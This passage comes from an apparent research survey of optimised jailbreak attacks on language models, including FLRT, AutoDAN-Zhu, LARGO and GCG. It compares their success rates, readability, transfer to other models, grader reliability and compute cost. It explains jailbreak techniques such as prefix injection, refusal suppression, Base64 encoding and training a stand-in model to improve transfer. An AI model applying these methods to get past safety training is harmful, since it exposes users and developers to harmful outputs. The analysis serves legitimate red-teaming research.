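This last weakness became visible when the search began with a long string of random tokens. The finished prompts contained patches of different languages and topics. One has passages in English, French and Japanese, with scattered words from other languages. Thompson and Sklar compare the process to crystallisation, in which crystals start growing at several places at once and meet at irregular boundaries.

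Each change to the prompt affects one token, and the easiest way to make that token more predictable is to fit it to its neighbours. Once a French patch has formed, putting an English word in the middle of it makes the text less fluent, even if the whole prompt would read better in English. This is the "an old boat" problem at the scale of a paragraph. The boundary between two patches adds only a few surprising tokens, and the longer the prompt, the less they affect its average fluency.

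The remedy is to change the starting text. The search can begin with an empty prompt or a single token and let it grow, so that there is only one patch, or it can begin with something a person wrote. In one example, the search started from a known role-play jailbreak and kept its character and some of its phrasing, but added an irrelevant theme about charts. The result was less coherent than the original.

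### Candidates from a language model

FLRT's search can insert and delete tokens as well as swap them. For each insertion or swap, it uses a language model to find tokens that would plausibly come next at that position and picks one at random. It then calculates the full loss for each changed prompt. It stores the best prompts found so far and can return to an earlier one if a round goes badly.

Thompson and Sklar describe FLRT as an improvement of GCG, but it doesn't use gradients to choose candidate tokens. It draws them from a language model's likely next tokens, as the gradient-free attack BEAST does. FLRT still needs white-box access, because its loss depends on the target's token probabilities or internal layers. Its success fits the finding by Geisler and colleagues that a good exact test can make up for a crude shortlist. A shortlist from a language model also helps keep prompts readable,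 since every candidate at least fits the words before it.

### Reading FLRT's results

The best-known results come from separate searches for each of the 520 requests in AdvBench, with GPT-4o as the grader.

| Model | Success | Perplexity of the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 7B | 99.4% | 12.8 |
| Llama 2 7B Chat | 96.0% | 32.9 |
| Llama 3 8B | 93.5% | 32.7 |
| Phi-3 mini | 95.4% | 287.4 |

In their introduction, Thompson and Sklar give the Llama 2 result as an example of prompts that appear similar to human writing, but the details of the experiment don't support this. These runs measured perplexity only with the target model and had no repetition penalty, and Thompson and Sklar note that the prompts often repeat tokens. The search was minimising this same perplexity, so the value of 33 shows that it was good at lowering perplexity but is weak evidence that a person could read the prompts.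 The success rate is still impressive, since Llama 2 had resisted both AutoDAN-Zhu and penalised GCG.

It isn't clear how much of the improvement came from matching the reference copy, because FLRT also changed the search and used longer prompts. Longer prompts reached lower losses in a separate test.

Another experiment used the corrected readability objective in a search for one universal prompt. The search used ten requests and three models, and included the repetition penalty and the perplexity of all three models.

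| Model | Success on unseen requests | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B Chat | 90% | 124 |
| Phi-3 mini | 88% | 123 |
| Vicuna 7B | 90% | 106 |

A single prompt worked on about nine in ten new requests on three models, which is in some ways a stronger result than a separate prompt for each request. The same prompt worked on only 3% of requests with Llama 3 8B, which was not part of the search.

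The prompt consists largely of English words and doesn't depend on repeating one token, but it still reads oddly. A long passage starts like a story about an approaching storm and turns into a string of abstract phrases. A jumble of formatting instructions follows the request. Thompson and Sklar write that they don't know what to make of the poetic part. On Llama 2, the universal prompt came from the search with better protection against unreadable text, yet it has nearly four times the perplexity of the single-request prompts, so a ranking by perplexity alone would place that search below the other.

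The paper also includes prompts for single requests from runs with the corrected objective. One, with a perplexity of 86, reads like sentences from several web pages joined together. Most of its phrases are ordinary English, but it moves from product design to printed T-shirts with no apparent purpose.

### Asking readers

Zhang, Zhang and Shmatikov (2024), in *Adversarial Decoding*, tested the difference between fluent and readable text by comparing a perplexity filter with one that used GPT-4o to rate readability from 0 to 5. They set each filter to catch 80% of the jailbreak prompts that BEAST produced, then measured how many ordinary prompts it also flagged. The perplexity filter flagged 99% of them, because BEAST's prompts were more predictable than almost all of the ordinary ones. The readability filter flagged only 5%, so GPT-4o's ratings identified most of BEAST's prompts as unreadable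 despite their low perplexity.

Their own attack includes readability in the search. It prompts a language model to judge whether the text so far is readable and uses the relative strength of "Yes" and "No" as a score. Because this score is also a proxy, they tested it against human ratings. They generated texts at seven levels of the score, and three student volunteers rated them without knowing the levels. The average human rating rose from 1.55 out of 5 at the lowest level to 4.22 at the highest, while GPT-4o's rose from 0.30 to 3.55. The score therefore tracks human judgement, at least for these texts, which the researchers built from ordinary prompts rather than harmful requests. People gave higher ratings than GPT-4o at every level, including an average of 3.92 against 2.10 at the point where the attack stops rewarding further readability.

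In a larger survey using actual jailbreak prompts, Basani and Zhang (2024), in *GASP*, showed 52 people, mostly university students, five prompts from each of four attacks, without saying which attack had produced them. The attacks were GCG, an AutoDAN that appears to be AutoDAN-Liu, and two methods that train a language model to write suffixes, AdvPrompter and their own GASP. They report that 79.23% of participants found GASP's prompts the easiest to read, and 16.15% AdvPrompter's. These percentages are probably shares of 260 judgements, five from each person, because they match 206 and 42 out of 260 but not whole numbers of people out of 52. Participants found the GCG and AutoDAN prompts harder to understand and more often thought them suspicious.

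The survey supports the view that text written by a language model reads better than text assembled by a search. Neither study asked people about prompts from FLRT or AutoDAN-Zhu. The evidence that those prompts are readable is their perplexity and the examples selected for publication.

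## Why readable prompts work and when they transfer to other models

AutoDAN-Zhu's published prompts often resemble something a person would try. Some set the request in a story, and others demand an answer in a particular format. If these features cause the jailbreak, a developer who reads the prompts can learn what refusal training failed to cover. If they are only a by-product of generating fluent text, reading the prompts could mislead the developer.

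Whether a readable prompt transfers to other models gives some evidence about why it works. Two models are more likely to process a sentence's meaning similarly than to be vulnerable to the same odd tokens, so a prompt that works through its meaning should transfer more easily.

### Strategies that nobody supplied

Zhu and colleagues gave their algorithm no examples of jailbreaks but recognised two kinds of strategy in the suffixes it generated for Vicuna 7B.

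One is "shifting domains", in which the suffix moves the task to an unusual setting. For the chatbot that refuses to write poems about boats, the suffix might ask for the poem as part of a story set in an invented city, only in Korean, or inside a Python program.

The other is "detailizing instructions", in which the suffix adds many requirements for the answer. For example, the boat poem might have to be in bullet points, include quotations from a book that may not exist, or use several styles at once.

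The search began without a jailbreak, but it drew on knowledge of how people write. Its readability objective is Vicuna's own estimate of which words come next, and Vicuna learned from human text. After "Write a poem about a boat", people often go on to name a setting, a language or a format. A search for likely continuations would produce such phrases even if they didn't help the attack, and the attack objective favours the ones that make compliance more likely. This selection among ordinary continuations seems enough to explain the strategies, although Zhu and colleagues suggest that they may support earlier findings of emergent deception in language models.

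### Competing objectives and mismatched generalisation

Zhu and colleagues use a theory about hand-written jailbreaks to explain why the strategies work. The theory comes from *Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023), which studied attacks on GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.3 and proposed two ways that refusal training fails.

"Competing objectives" arise because developers train a model to predict text, follow instructions and refuse harmful requests, and a prompt can set these aims against each other. In an attack called prefix injection, the user tells the model to begin its reply with a cheerful agreement. The model has been trained to follow harmless instructions, and this one looks harmless. After the model writes the agreement, a refusal is an unlikely continuation. GCG's target opening relies on the same effect, but in prefix injection the user requests the opening directly.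 Another attack, refusal suppression, forbids apologies and other words common in refusals.

Wei and colleagues tested whether the content of these instructions mattered. When they replaced the cheerful opening with "Hello!", GPT-4 no longer gave the harmful answers. When they reversed the rules of refusal suppression, so that the prompt encouraged apologies, the attack failed on every request in the dataset. The altered prompts were still fluent and had the same structure, so fluency alone can't explain why the originals worked.

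"Mismatched generalisation" arises because a model learns from a far wider range of text than its refusal training covers, so it may understand requests in forms it never learned to refuse. The main example is Base64, which encodes any data as ordinary characters. Large models learn it from internet text, but refusal training probably contains no Base64 requests. Ciphers, translation and unusual output formats can exploit the same gap. Encoding the request mattered more than encoding the reply, and doing both worked best.

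Wei and colleagues then used the two ideas to design new attacks. These succeeded on over 96% of the harmful requests tested, including all 32 from the developers' own red-teaming. This success supports the ideas more strongly than classifying old attacks would, although the models tested are from 2023.

Zhu and colleagues attribute the success of domain shifts to mismatched generalisation, since refusal training is unlikely to include invented cities or Python programs. They attribute the success of detailed instructions to competing objectives, since a refusal would violate many specific instructions at once.

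The match between strategies and causes is plausible but loose. Wei and colleagues list unusual output formats under mismatched generalisation, whereas Zhu and colleagues list output formats under competing objectives. They also classify role-play differently. Wei and colleagues explain the DAN prompt by its dense instructions and required opening, which create competing objectives, while Zhu and colleagues group role-play with domain shifts. If the same strategy can illustrate either cause, finding it in a prompt is weak evidence of which cause was at work. Zhu and colleagues also did not run a control like the one Wei and colleagues used, which changes the strategy and keeps the rest of the prompt the same.

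*A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) still describes the two causes as a prominent hypothesis and the reasons for jailbreaks as insufficiently understood. It tries to make the theory more precise by examining which domains of language each stage of training covered.

### Suffixes with no visible strategy

LARGO's suffixes are harder to explain this way. Li, Wang and Mao print examples about a software update, a delivery date and someone's reading speed. The equivalent for the boat request would be "Write a poem about a boat" followed by a paragraph about a late parcel. The paragraph would contain no fictional setting or instructions about the answer.

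Competing objectives don't explain these prompts well, because the irrelevant paragraph after the harmful request contains no instruction that would compete with refusal. Mismatched generalisation is a better explanation, since refusal training probably includes few harmful requests followed by such a paragraph. But then almost any irrelevant paragraph should work, whereas the ones that the models wrote from random vectors succeeded far less often than the optimised ones.

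That control did not hold fluency constant. On Llama 2 7B, the random paragraphs had an average perplexity of 179 and the optimised ones 65. On Phi-3, the averages were 537 and 54. Li, Wang and Mao take this gap as a sign that the optimised vectors mean more to the model, but some of the difference in success could also come from fluency. Ordinary paragraphs with the same perplexity as LARGO's would have been a better control.

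In several of the printed examples, the model combined the subject of the request with that of the suffix and included names or details from the suffix in its answer. A comparable reply to the boat request would be a poem about a boat carrying the late parcel. The irrelevant paragraph may therefore change how the model interprets the whole task, which would be a domain shift that isn't obvious from the suffix alone. A few selected examples can't establish this, but they show that a suffix can influence the content of a reply even when it seems unrelated to the request.

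### Taking a prompt apart

Thompson and Sklar deleted parts of FLRT's universal prompt to test which ones matter. The prompt's prefix starts with a few disconnected words, followed by the storm story and the abstract phrases. Its suffix is the jumbled formatting instructions.

| What remained of the prompt | Success on Llama 2 7B Chat |
|---|---|
| Everything | 90% |
| Prefix up to the early part of the storm story, request, suffix | 76% |
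| Opening words of the prefix, request, suffix | 54% |
| Request and suffix | 43% |
| Prefix and request | 1% |

The suffix is essential. The prefix is useless alone, but adding it to the suffix more than doubles the success rate. If the two effects simply added up, the whole prompt would succeed about 44% of the time.

A reader could see both of AutoDAN-Zhu's strategies here, a story before the request and detailed instructions after it, but the instructions are too garbled to follow. The abstract phrases that make up most of the prefix tell no story, yet they still add 14 percentage points. Thompson and Sklar write that the formatting instructions may reflect the preferences of the reference copies that FLRT tries to match. They also think the open brackets in many of their prompts confuse the context or provide a narrative excuse for the request. They did not test either idea.

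Deleting text also shortens the prompt, and FLRT's longer prompts generally reached lower losses. Replacing each passage with neutral text of the same length would separate the effect of its content from that of its length. The results come from one prompt on one model, so they can't show that suffixes generally matter more than prefixes.

### Cause or by-product

Fluent text is nearly always about something, so a reader who looks for a strategy in a readable suffix will probably find one. AutoDAN-Zhu almost never succeeded without its attack objective, so fluency alone does not cause the jailbreak. But this result does not show whether the objective selects for the strategy a reader sees or for particular words that happen to express it.

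Paraphrasing the prompts would help test whether they work because of their visible strategy. If they do, a paraphrase that keeps the strategy should still succeed. The closest test on gradient-made prompts comes from work on the Adversarial Prompt Translator, which inferred two style instructions from gibberish suffixes and added them to a hand-written jailbreak. The plain-language instructions strengthened the jailbreak without the suffixes' original tokens.

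Pan, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *A Causal Perspective for Enhancing Jailbreak Attack and Defense*, looked for visible causes on a larger scale. They combined 100 jailbreak templates with 50 harmful requests and tested the resulting prompts on seven models, for a total of 35,000 attempts. They labelled the prompts for 37 features that a person can recognise, then trained a model to estimate which features directly influence the outcome and which are only correlated with it. In that model's estimates, giving someone in the prompt an idealised positive character and dividing the task into more steps were direct causes. The second resembles AutoDAN-Zhu's detailed instructions.

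A hundred templates differ in many ways at once, so the estimated causes depend heavily on the statistical method. Pan and colleagues provide more direct evidence. They rewrote prompts to strengthen the chosen features, and success rates rose. Their templates were hand-written or came from public collections, so the result shows that visible features can cause jailbreaks, but not that they do so in prompts generated by gradient-based optimisation.

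Detailed instructions may also work better in combination. Shida, Imai and Kansa (2026), in *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment*, tested this on gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI. A table contrasting good and bad answers worked in one of seven categories of harm. Also asking the model to rate its own answer raised this to five, and adding an expert role made no further difference. Shida and colleagues see this as mismatched generalisation and argue that the extra tasks overload the model's safety reasoning.

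The evidence for that explanation is weak. The experiment did not measure overload, its success rates are fractions of only seven categories, and it gives a separate result for just one of the three elements. More instructions would also make refusal harder if competing objectives were the cause, so the experiment doesn't favour one cause over the other.

There is good evidence that the meaning of a hand-written jailbreak affects whether it works. The same is plausible for AutoDAN-Zhu's prompts, but nobody has tested it directly. LARGO's suffixes show that a readable prompt can work without any strategy a reader would notice.

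### Transfer to commercial models

Zhu and colleagues optimised prompts on Vicuna 7B alone and sent them to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 through Microsoft's Azure service. The table shows the share of prompts that jailbroke each model.

| Attack | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| GCG | 16.7% | 0% |
| Penalised GCG | 12.2% | 5.0% |
| AutoDAN-Zhu | 66.1% | 29.4% |

AutoDAN-Zhu led by a wide margin even though Azure's input filter stopped more of its prompts than of GCG's. Penalised GCG gained little from its fluency term, but its suffixes for Vicuna were still far from readable. These success rates come from the grader that looks for stock refusal phrases. The researchers checked it by hand and found that it overstated success on GPT-3.5 by about 15 percentage points, which is too little to close the gap.

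The comparison used GCG suffixes optimised on only one model. Zou and colleagues had reported much better transfer to GPT-3.5 for suffixes optimised on several models together, so Zhu and colleagues claim better transfer than GCG only when an attacker has a single model or little training data.

FLRT's universal prompt, optimised on three open models, transferred unevenly to other models. It succeeded on 69% of requests to GPT-3.5, but on only 15% to the original GPT-4, 14% to GPT-4 Turbo and 12% to GPT-4o. It succeeded on just 3% to Llama 3 8B, even though Llama 2, from the same developer, was one of the three models used for optimisation. Separate FLRT searches on Llama 3 8B had high success, so the model was vulnerable to other low-perplexity prompts.

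### Transfer between open models

Li, Wang and Mao took the LARGO and GCG suffixes that had succeeded on one open model and tried them on others without further optimisation.

| Optimised on | Tested on | GCG | LARGO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | Llama 2 13B | 5.1% | 13.1% |
| Llama 2 7B | Phi-3 4B | 1.3% | 19.0% |
| Llama 2 7B | Qwen 2.5 14B | 3.9% | 13.1% |
| Llama 2 13B | Llama 2 7B | 12.5% | 31.4% |
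| Llama 2 13B | Phi-3 4B | 7.5% | 23.5% |
| Llama 2 13B | Qwen 2.5 14B | 12.5% | 8.8% |
| Phi-3 4B | Llama 2 7B | 0.9% | 12.0% |
| Phi-3 4B | Llama 2 13B | 0.9% | 7.6% |
| Phi-3 4B | Qwen 2.5 14B | 2.8% | 13.3% |

LARGO's suffixes transferred better in eight of the nine pairs. In the exception, 9 of 102 LARGO suffixes transferred, compared with 5 of 40 GCG suffixes, so that result is based on small numbers. Even in the best case, more than two-thirds of LARGO's suffixes failed on the new model.

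Li, Wang and Mao attribute the advantage to "higher-level semantic vulnerabilities" that different models share. If so, readers can't see the relevant meaning, because a paragraph about a delivery date has no obvious connection with the request. Another possible explanation is that different models process fluent text in similar ways because it resembles the text they were all trained on, whereas their responses to gibberish may depend more on incidental details of each model's training.

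### Gibberish that transfers well

Newer results with gibberish suffixes show that readability isn't necessary for transfer. Xiao and colleagues improved the GCG search by running many short searches, continuing only the most promising suffixes and focusing more on the requests that were hardest to jailbreak. The table gives their main results, for suffixes optimised on Llama 2 7B Chat alone.

| Tested on | Plain GCG | Improved search |
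|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B Chat (source) | 43.7% | 78.7% |
| Mistral 7B | 79.0% | 93.2% |
| GPT-3.5 | 43.3% | 80.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash model | 44.8% | 56.7% |
| Gemma 7B | 5.8% | 7.2% |

The improved suffixes did better on GPT-3.5 than AutoDAN-Zhu's prompts, but the two evaluations used different versions of the model, different test sets and different graders. Even plain GCG reached 43.3% from a single source model, so the 16.7% in the experiment by Zhu and colleagues probably understates how well gibberish suffixes can transfer. Part of AutoDAN-Zhu's lead over GCG in that experiment may have come from weak GCG suffixes.

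The table also shows that transfer depends heavily on the target model. The suffixes worked better on Mistral 7B than on the model they were optimised for, and they hardly worked on Gemma 7B. A high transfer rate can therefore reflect a weak target as well as a strong prompt.

The commercial models used in transfer tests of readable prompts made with gradients date from 2023 and 2024. Evidence on newer models comes from readable prompts made without gradients, and it is mixed. The diffusion-based Inpainting attack succeeded on about half of the requests to ChatGPT-5, but ECHO's prompts succeeded on only a tenth of the requests to GPT-5.4. Different budgets and graders may explain some of this gap.

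### The push away from refusal

Studies of models' internal states try to explain transfer without relying on how a prompt reads. In *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models*, Ball, Hasrati and colleagues (2025) generated 10,000 GCG suffixes for each of four open models and tested the suffixes on requests they had not been optimised for.

They used the refusal direction, which they calculated by subtracting a model's average internal state after harmless requests from its average state after harmful ones. Call this direction v, the state after a plain request a₀ and the state after the request with a suffix a₁. The suffix push is

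push = a₀ · v − a₁ · v

The dot product measures how far a state extends along the refusal direction. If the boat request scores 8 alone and 3 with a suffix, the push is 5.

Suffixes with a larger push transferred better to new requests on all four models. When the other measures were average, a push one standard deviation above average multiplied the odds of success by about 21 on Qwen 2.5 3B and about 3 on Llama 3.2 1B. Similarity in meaning between the original and new requests mattered much less, multiplying the odds by at most 1.9.

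Most of this evidence is correlational, but Ball and colleagues also added a term to GCG's objective that rewards a larger push. On Llama 3.2, the best setting raised the success rate from 1.4% to 2.1%, while stronger rewards lowered it to about 1%. The push evidently matters, but rewarding it too strongly comes at the expense of something else that success depends on.

These findings cover only gibberish suffixes, but they may also explain why LARGO's suffixes work. A paragraph about a delivery could push the model's state away from refusal without containing a strategy that a person would recognise. Testing this would require the same measurements on LARGO's suffixes.

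### Attention just before the reply

In *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers*, Ben-Tov, Geva and Sharif (2025) traced where a GCG suffix has its effect, working mainly with Gemma 2 2B. Chat software inserts a few marker tokens between the user's message and the model's reply, and attention carries information from earlier tokens to these markers.

When the researchers blocked attention from the suffix to the markers, nearly all the successful jailbreaks they tested failed. Blocking other routes had much less effect. When they copied the attention output at the markers from successful attacks into failed ones, most of the failed attacks succeeded. Much of the jailbreak is therefore in place before the model produces its first word.

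They next measured how much of the attention output at the last marker came from each part of the prompt. If c is the contribution from the suffix and t is the total from all tokens, the suffix's dominance is

dominance = (c · t) / (t · t)

The scores of all the parts add up to 1, so a suffix with a score of 0.7 leaves 0.3 for the request and everything else. GCG suffixes were more than 1.5 times as dominant as the other text the researchers appended, which included irrelevant facts, formatting instructions and a hand-written style of jailbreak. Suffixes that worked on more requests tended to be more dominant, with a correlation of 0.55 at the most informative layer.

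Position could help explain why FLRT's ablation found the suffix essential, because the suffix comes right before the markers and the prefix is much further away. But Ben-Tov and colleagues optimised only gibberish suffixes. Hand-written jailbreaks have lower dominance, which suggests that readable prompts may succeed without suppressing the request's influence as much, perhaps because their meaning contributes to the attack. Nobody has yet shown this for AutoDAN-Zhu's or LARGO's prompts.

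### Models that represent text alike

In *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025) examined a wider range of prompts by applying 33 jailbreak strategies to 313 harmful requests. They collected ten replies to each prompt from each of 20 open models, and defined a jailbreak's strength on a model as its average score over the ten replies.

Researchers compared pairs of models by finding the nearest neighbours of 10,000 harmless prompts in each model's internal states. The more neighbours two models shared, the more similarly they represented text. A jailbreak's strength on one model was always a good predictor of its success on the other when the two were very similar, but only sometimes when they were dissimilar.

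The researchers then made models more alike by training one, the student, on another's answers to harmless instructions. They included the student's own refusals in the training data so that it would still refuse harmful requests. In one pair, similarity rose from 0.28 to 0.42. Jailbreaks that worked well on the student then transferred better to the other model, as did new GCG suffixes optimised on the student. An attacker could therefore build a better stand-in for a commercial chatbot by training a model on the chatbot's ordinary replies, without sending it any harmful requests.

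Angell and colleagues conclude that jailbreaks exploit a deeper flaw in how models represent text, not just a failure of safety training to generalise. Their experiment is evidence that shared representations matter for transfer, but it doesn't rule out mismatched generalisation as the original weakness. Refusal training acts on those representations, so two models that represent a prompt similarly may fail to refuse it for the same reason.

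## Comparing attacks: graders, perplexity measurements and compute

Published success rates for AutoDAN-Zhu on one model, Llama 2 7B Chat, range from 1% to 92%. Most come from papers that used AutoDAN-Zhu as a baseline for their own attacks. One of these is *AdvPrompter* (2024), which trains a language model to write suffixes. The two main ways of judging success in these papers are searching the reply for stock refusal phrases and having a language model grade it.

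| Source and set-up | Success by refusal phrases | Success by model grader | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhu and colleagues, usual balance | – | 11.3% | 225 |
| Zhu and colleagues, more weight on the attack | – | 35.0% | 769 |
| Guo, Yu and colleagues, no system prompt | 92% | 68% | 152 |
| Guo, Yu and colleagues, with system prompt | 76% | 18% | – |
| Wang and colleagues, one suffix per request | 84% | 63% | 39 |
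| *AdvPrompter*, one suffix per request | 20.9% | – | 429 |
| *AdvPrompter*, universal suffix | 1.0% | – | 374 |
| Thompson and Sklar | – | 31.0% (grader not stated) | 769 |

The choice of grader explains part of the spread, but the rates based only on refusal phrases still range from 1% to 92%, so other differences must matter too.

### Where FLRT's comparison table comes from

Thompson and Sklar compare FLRT with six earlier attacks on Llama 2 but don't say where each figure comes from. For AutoDAN-Zhu, they give a perplexity of 769 and a success rate of 31.0%. The appendix of the AutoDAN-Zhu paper reports the same perplexity, but a success rate of 35.0%, for runs that gave the attack objective more weight. Thompson and Sklar's figures probably come from those runs, perhaps as reported in another version of the paper.

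The comparison may be uneven because Zhu and colleagues optimised each suffix on one request and tested it on 25 others, while FLRT searched for a new prompt for each request and tested it on that request.

Other rows have similar problems. The AdvPrompter row combines the 23.4% success rate of one version, which had a perplexity of 158.8, with the 86.8 perplexity of another, which had a success rate of 8.0%. The ASETF row gives 37.0% success at a perplexity of 32.6, but Wang and colleagues report 74% at that perplexity, and 37% only after ChatGPT had paraphrased the prompts as a defence. At 74%, ASETF would rank second in the table instead of fourth, behind FLRT at 96%, though ASETF's grader was lenient.

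### Searching for refusal phrases

Papers that search for refusal phrases don't all apply the same test. Zhu and colleagues check only how a reply begins. Guo, Yu and colleagues search the whole reply for phrases including "unethical", "Hello!" and "As an". This test can understate success. For example, if the chatbot from the earlier examples wrote a poem with the line "As an old boat leaves the quay", the poem would count as a refusal. For AutoDAN-Liu on Llama 2, the test gave a success rate of 60%, compared with 66% when GPT-4 was the grader.

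More often, phrase matching overstates success, because a reply can avoid every phrase on the list and still be useless. On the 600 replies that Zhu and colleagues labelled by hand, it overstated success by 10 percentage points for Vicuna 7B, 15 for GPT-3.5 and 9 for GPT-4. They also tested a trained classifier and GPT-4, with two sets of grading instructions, as graders. GPT-4 agreed best with the human labels, but phrase matching came close on F1, a score that penalises both false alarms and misses. They concluded that phrase matching is good enough if the list suits the target model, and used it for most of their experiments, but not for those on Llama 2.

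Their estimate of the error doesn't apply to other experiments. In Guo, Yu and colleagues' results for AutoDAN-Zhu on Llama 2, phrase matching and GPT-4 differ by 24 points without a system prompt and by 58 points with one.

The error can also favour one attack over another. When Guo, Yu and colleagues sent prompts optimised on Vicuna to GPT-3.5, the success rates measured by phrase matching were 62% for AutoDAN-Zhu and 18% for GCG. With GPT-4 as the grader, they were 34% and 16%, which cut AutoDAN-Zhu's lead from 44 points to 18. The researchers explain that both AutoDAN methods often produce off-topic replies, which phrase matching can't detect.

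Phrase matching is least informative when the search also uses it to decide when to stop, as GCG's search did in the same paper. GCG scored 100% on Vicuna, Guanaco and Mistral by phrase matching, but only 92%, 84% and 42% by GPT-4 grading.

### How reliable are model graders?

*An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks* (Boreiko, Panfilov and colleagues, 2024) includes a larger check of model graders. Two of the researchers independently labelled 2,000 replies without knowing which attack or model had produced them. They counted a reply as a successful jailbreak only if it was both harmful and relevant to the request.

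| Grader | Accuracy | Failed attacks it accepted | Successful attacks it missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench's grader (Llama 2 13B) | 92% | 4% | 18% |
| Llama 3 70B, the researchers' instructions | 91% | 10% | 6% |
| Llama 3 70B, JailbreakBench's instructions | 84% | 3% | 42% |
| Gemma 2 9B, the researchers' instructions | 91% | 8% | 14% |
| Llama Guard 7B | 77% | 8% | 52% |

Llama 3 70B missed 6% or 42% of the successful attacks, depending on its instructions. Boreiko and colleagues think the model often needs to be told which kinds of content count as harmful, so their instructions list them.

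Errors of this size can change a published result considerably. If r is the true success rate, m the share of successes a grader misses and f the share of failures it accepts, then

reported rate = r · (1 − m) + (1 − r) · f

An attack that truly succeeds 60% of the time would score about 51% with HarmBench's grader, 60% with Llama 3 under the researchers' instructions, and 36% with Llama 3 under JailbreakBench's instructions. These corrections are rough because m and f depend on the replies. A compliant opening followed by vague text is harder to grade than a flat refusal. Some newer evaluations, such as ECHO's, have several graders judge the same replies, which makes them less dependent on any one grader.

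A yes-or-no grader also gives a vague answer and a complete one the same score if it accepts both. StrongREJECT avoids this by rating how specific and convincing an answer is as well. Suppose the chatbot opens with "Sure, here is a poem about a boat", writes one bland line about water and stops. Phrase matching would count this as a success, but StrongREJECT would give it little credit. Attacks that force a compliant opening often produce such replies, which may be why LARGO's success rate on Llama 2 7B fell when StrongREJECT was the grader.

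### Attempts, requests and system prompts

Phrase matching put AutoDAN-Zhu's success rate at 92% in one paper and 20.9% in another. The number of attempts may explain much of this difference. Grading can't be the main reason, since both papers used phrase matching. Guo, Yu and colleagues generated eight suffixes per request and selected one of the replies, whereas the 20.9% in *AdvPrompter* is for a single suffix. If each attempt had an independent 20.9% chance of success, at least one of eight would succeed 85% of the time.

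In practice, extra attempts raise the success rate by less than this, because some requests are harder than others. AdvPrompter's suffixes succeeded on 33.4% of unseen requests to Vicuna 7B with one attempt and 87.5% with ten. Ten independent attempts would have reached 98% if all the requests had been equally hard.

Small test sets add random error. With 50 requests, a measured success rate of 68% has a margin of error of about 13 percentage points, and with 25 requests a single reply changes the rate by four points. The rate also depends on which requests are chosen. Zhu and colleagues took the first 50 in AdvBench, while Guo, Yu and colleagues picked 50 that covered many topics with few duplicates. On Vicuna, COLD-Attack succeeded on 86% of the latter 50 and 93% of all 520 requests in AdvBench.

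A system prompt can change the results more than either. With Llama 2's default system prompt, AutoDAN-Zhu's success rate fell by 50 percentage points when GPT-4 graded the responses but by only 16 with phrase matching, so a paper that used phrase matching alone would have missed most of the drop. Following a change in Meta's guidance in August 2023, Zhu and colleagues left Llama 2's system prompt empty, so a system prompt doesn't explain the low rate of 11.3% they measured. Zou and colleagues had kept the older default prompt, so their GCG results on Llama 2 come from a differently protected model.

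### One attack, four perplexities

Perplexity figures disagree even more than success rates. The table shows four measurements of suffixes optimised on Vicuna 7B.

| Source | Model that measured perplexity | Text measured | GCG | AutoDAN-Zhu |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guo, Yu and colleagues | Vicuna 7B | Apparently the whole prompt | 822 | 33 |
| Wang and colleagues | Vicuna 7B | Whole prompt | 1,214 | 44 |
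| *AdvPrompter* | Llama 2 7B, without chat training | Suffix | 92,471 | 83 |
| Zhu and colleagues | Vicuna 13B | Suffix | 287,884 | 12 |

The largest difference comes from whether the measurement includes the request, because including it lowers the perplexity measured for a gibberish suffix. If the request and suffix have the same length, the perplexity of the whole prompt is the square root of the product of their perplexities. For example, a request with a perplexity of 20 followed by a GCG suffix with a perplexity of 287,884 gives about 2,400. With an AutoDAN-Zhu suffix, which has a perplexity of 12, the result is about 15. GCG's perplexity is therefore about 24,000 times as high as AutoDAN-Zhu's on the suffix alone, but only about 155 times as high on the whole prompt.

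Early stopping probably explains much of the remaining gap between 2,400 and 822. When Guo, Yu and colleagues' search stopped early, the suffixes may still have contained many of the predictable exclamation marks that GCG starts from. GCG's average perplexity was between 407 and 822 on the three models where it usually stopped early, but 5,740 on Llama 2, where it had to search for longer, even though perplexity was measured with the same model in all four cases.

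Perplexity can be measured on the suffix alone, with the request as context, as Zhu and colleagues and *AdvPrompter* do. This seems the better choice for comparing attacks, because a fluent request can't offset a bad suffix in the score. It also takes into account whether the suffix fits the request. Thompson and Sklar recommend measuring the whole prompt because an attack can be fluent by itself and still not fit. The whole-prompt figure is more relevant to a filter, which has to score a prompt without any marker of where the suffix begins.

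### Are AutoDAN-Zhu's prompts diverse?

The prompts from Zhu and colleagues got a Self-BLEU score of 1.00, the worst possible, in tests by Guo, Yu and colleagues, although Zhu and colleagues describe them as diverse. Self-BLEU measures how many short word sequences each text in a set shares with the others.

A set of suffixes can score 1.00 without all of them being the same. The usual version of Self-BLEU gives a text the maximum score if the set contains one exact copy of it, so a handful of quite different suffixes, each used for several requests, would score 1.00. A second measure in the same paper, the number of different word sequences divided by the total number, supports this reading. AutoDAN-Zhu scored 0.43 to 0.58, well above AutoDAN-Liu's 0.12 and 0.16 on Vicuna and Guanaco.

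Wang and colleagues included the requests when they measured Self-BLEU, and averaged the overlap over all pairs of prompts. AutoDAN-Zhu scored only 0.469 on Llama 2, which makes it not much more repetitive than ASETF, at 0.399. Prompts with random tokens as suffixes scored 0.355, and most of that must come from wording that the requests share, because random tokens rarely overlap.

Zhu and colleagues pointed to the variety of strategies in their examples and to the random draws that make separate runs differ. Their main experiments deliberately used one suffix for many requests. AutoDAN-Zhu can thus produce varied prompts over many runs without writing a new one for each request. The number of runs therefore matters to a red-teamer who wants many distinct test cases, and AutoDAN-Zhu's runs are slow.

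### Running time

Guo, Yu and colleagues timed the attacks on a single V100, an Nvidia graphics processor from 2017.

| Attack | Minutes per request |
|---|---|
| AutoDAN-Zhu | 353–355 |
| GCG | 157–235 |
| Penalised GCG | 158–242 |
| AutoDAN-Liu | 20–27 |
| COLD-Attack | 15–28 |
| PEZ | 8–9 |
| GBDA | 8–9 |

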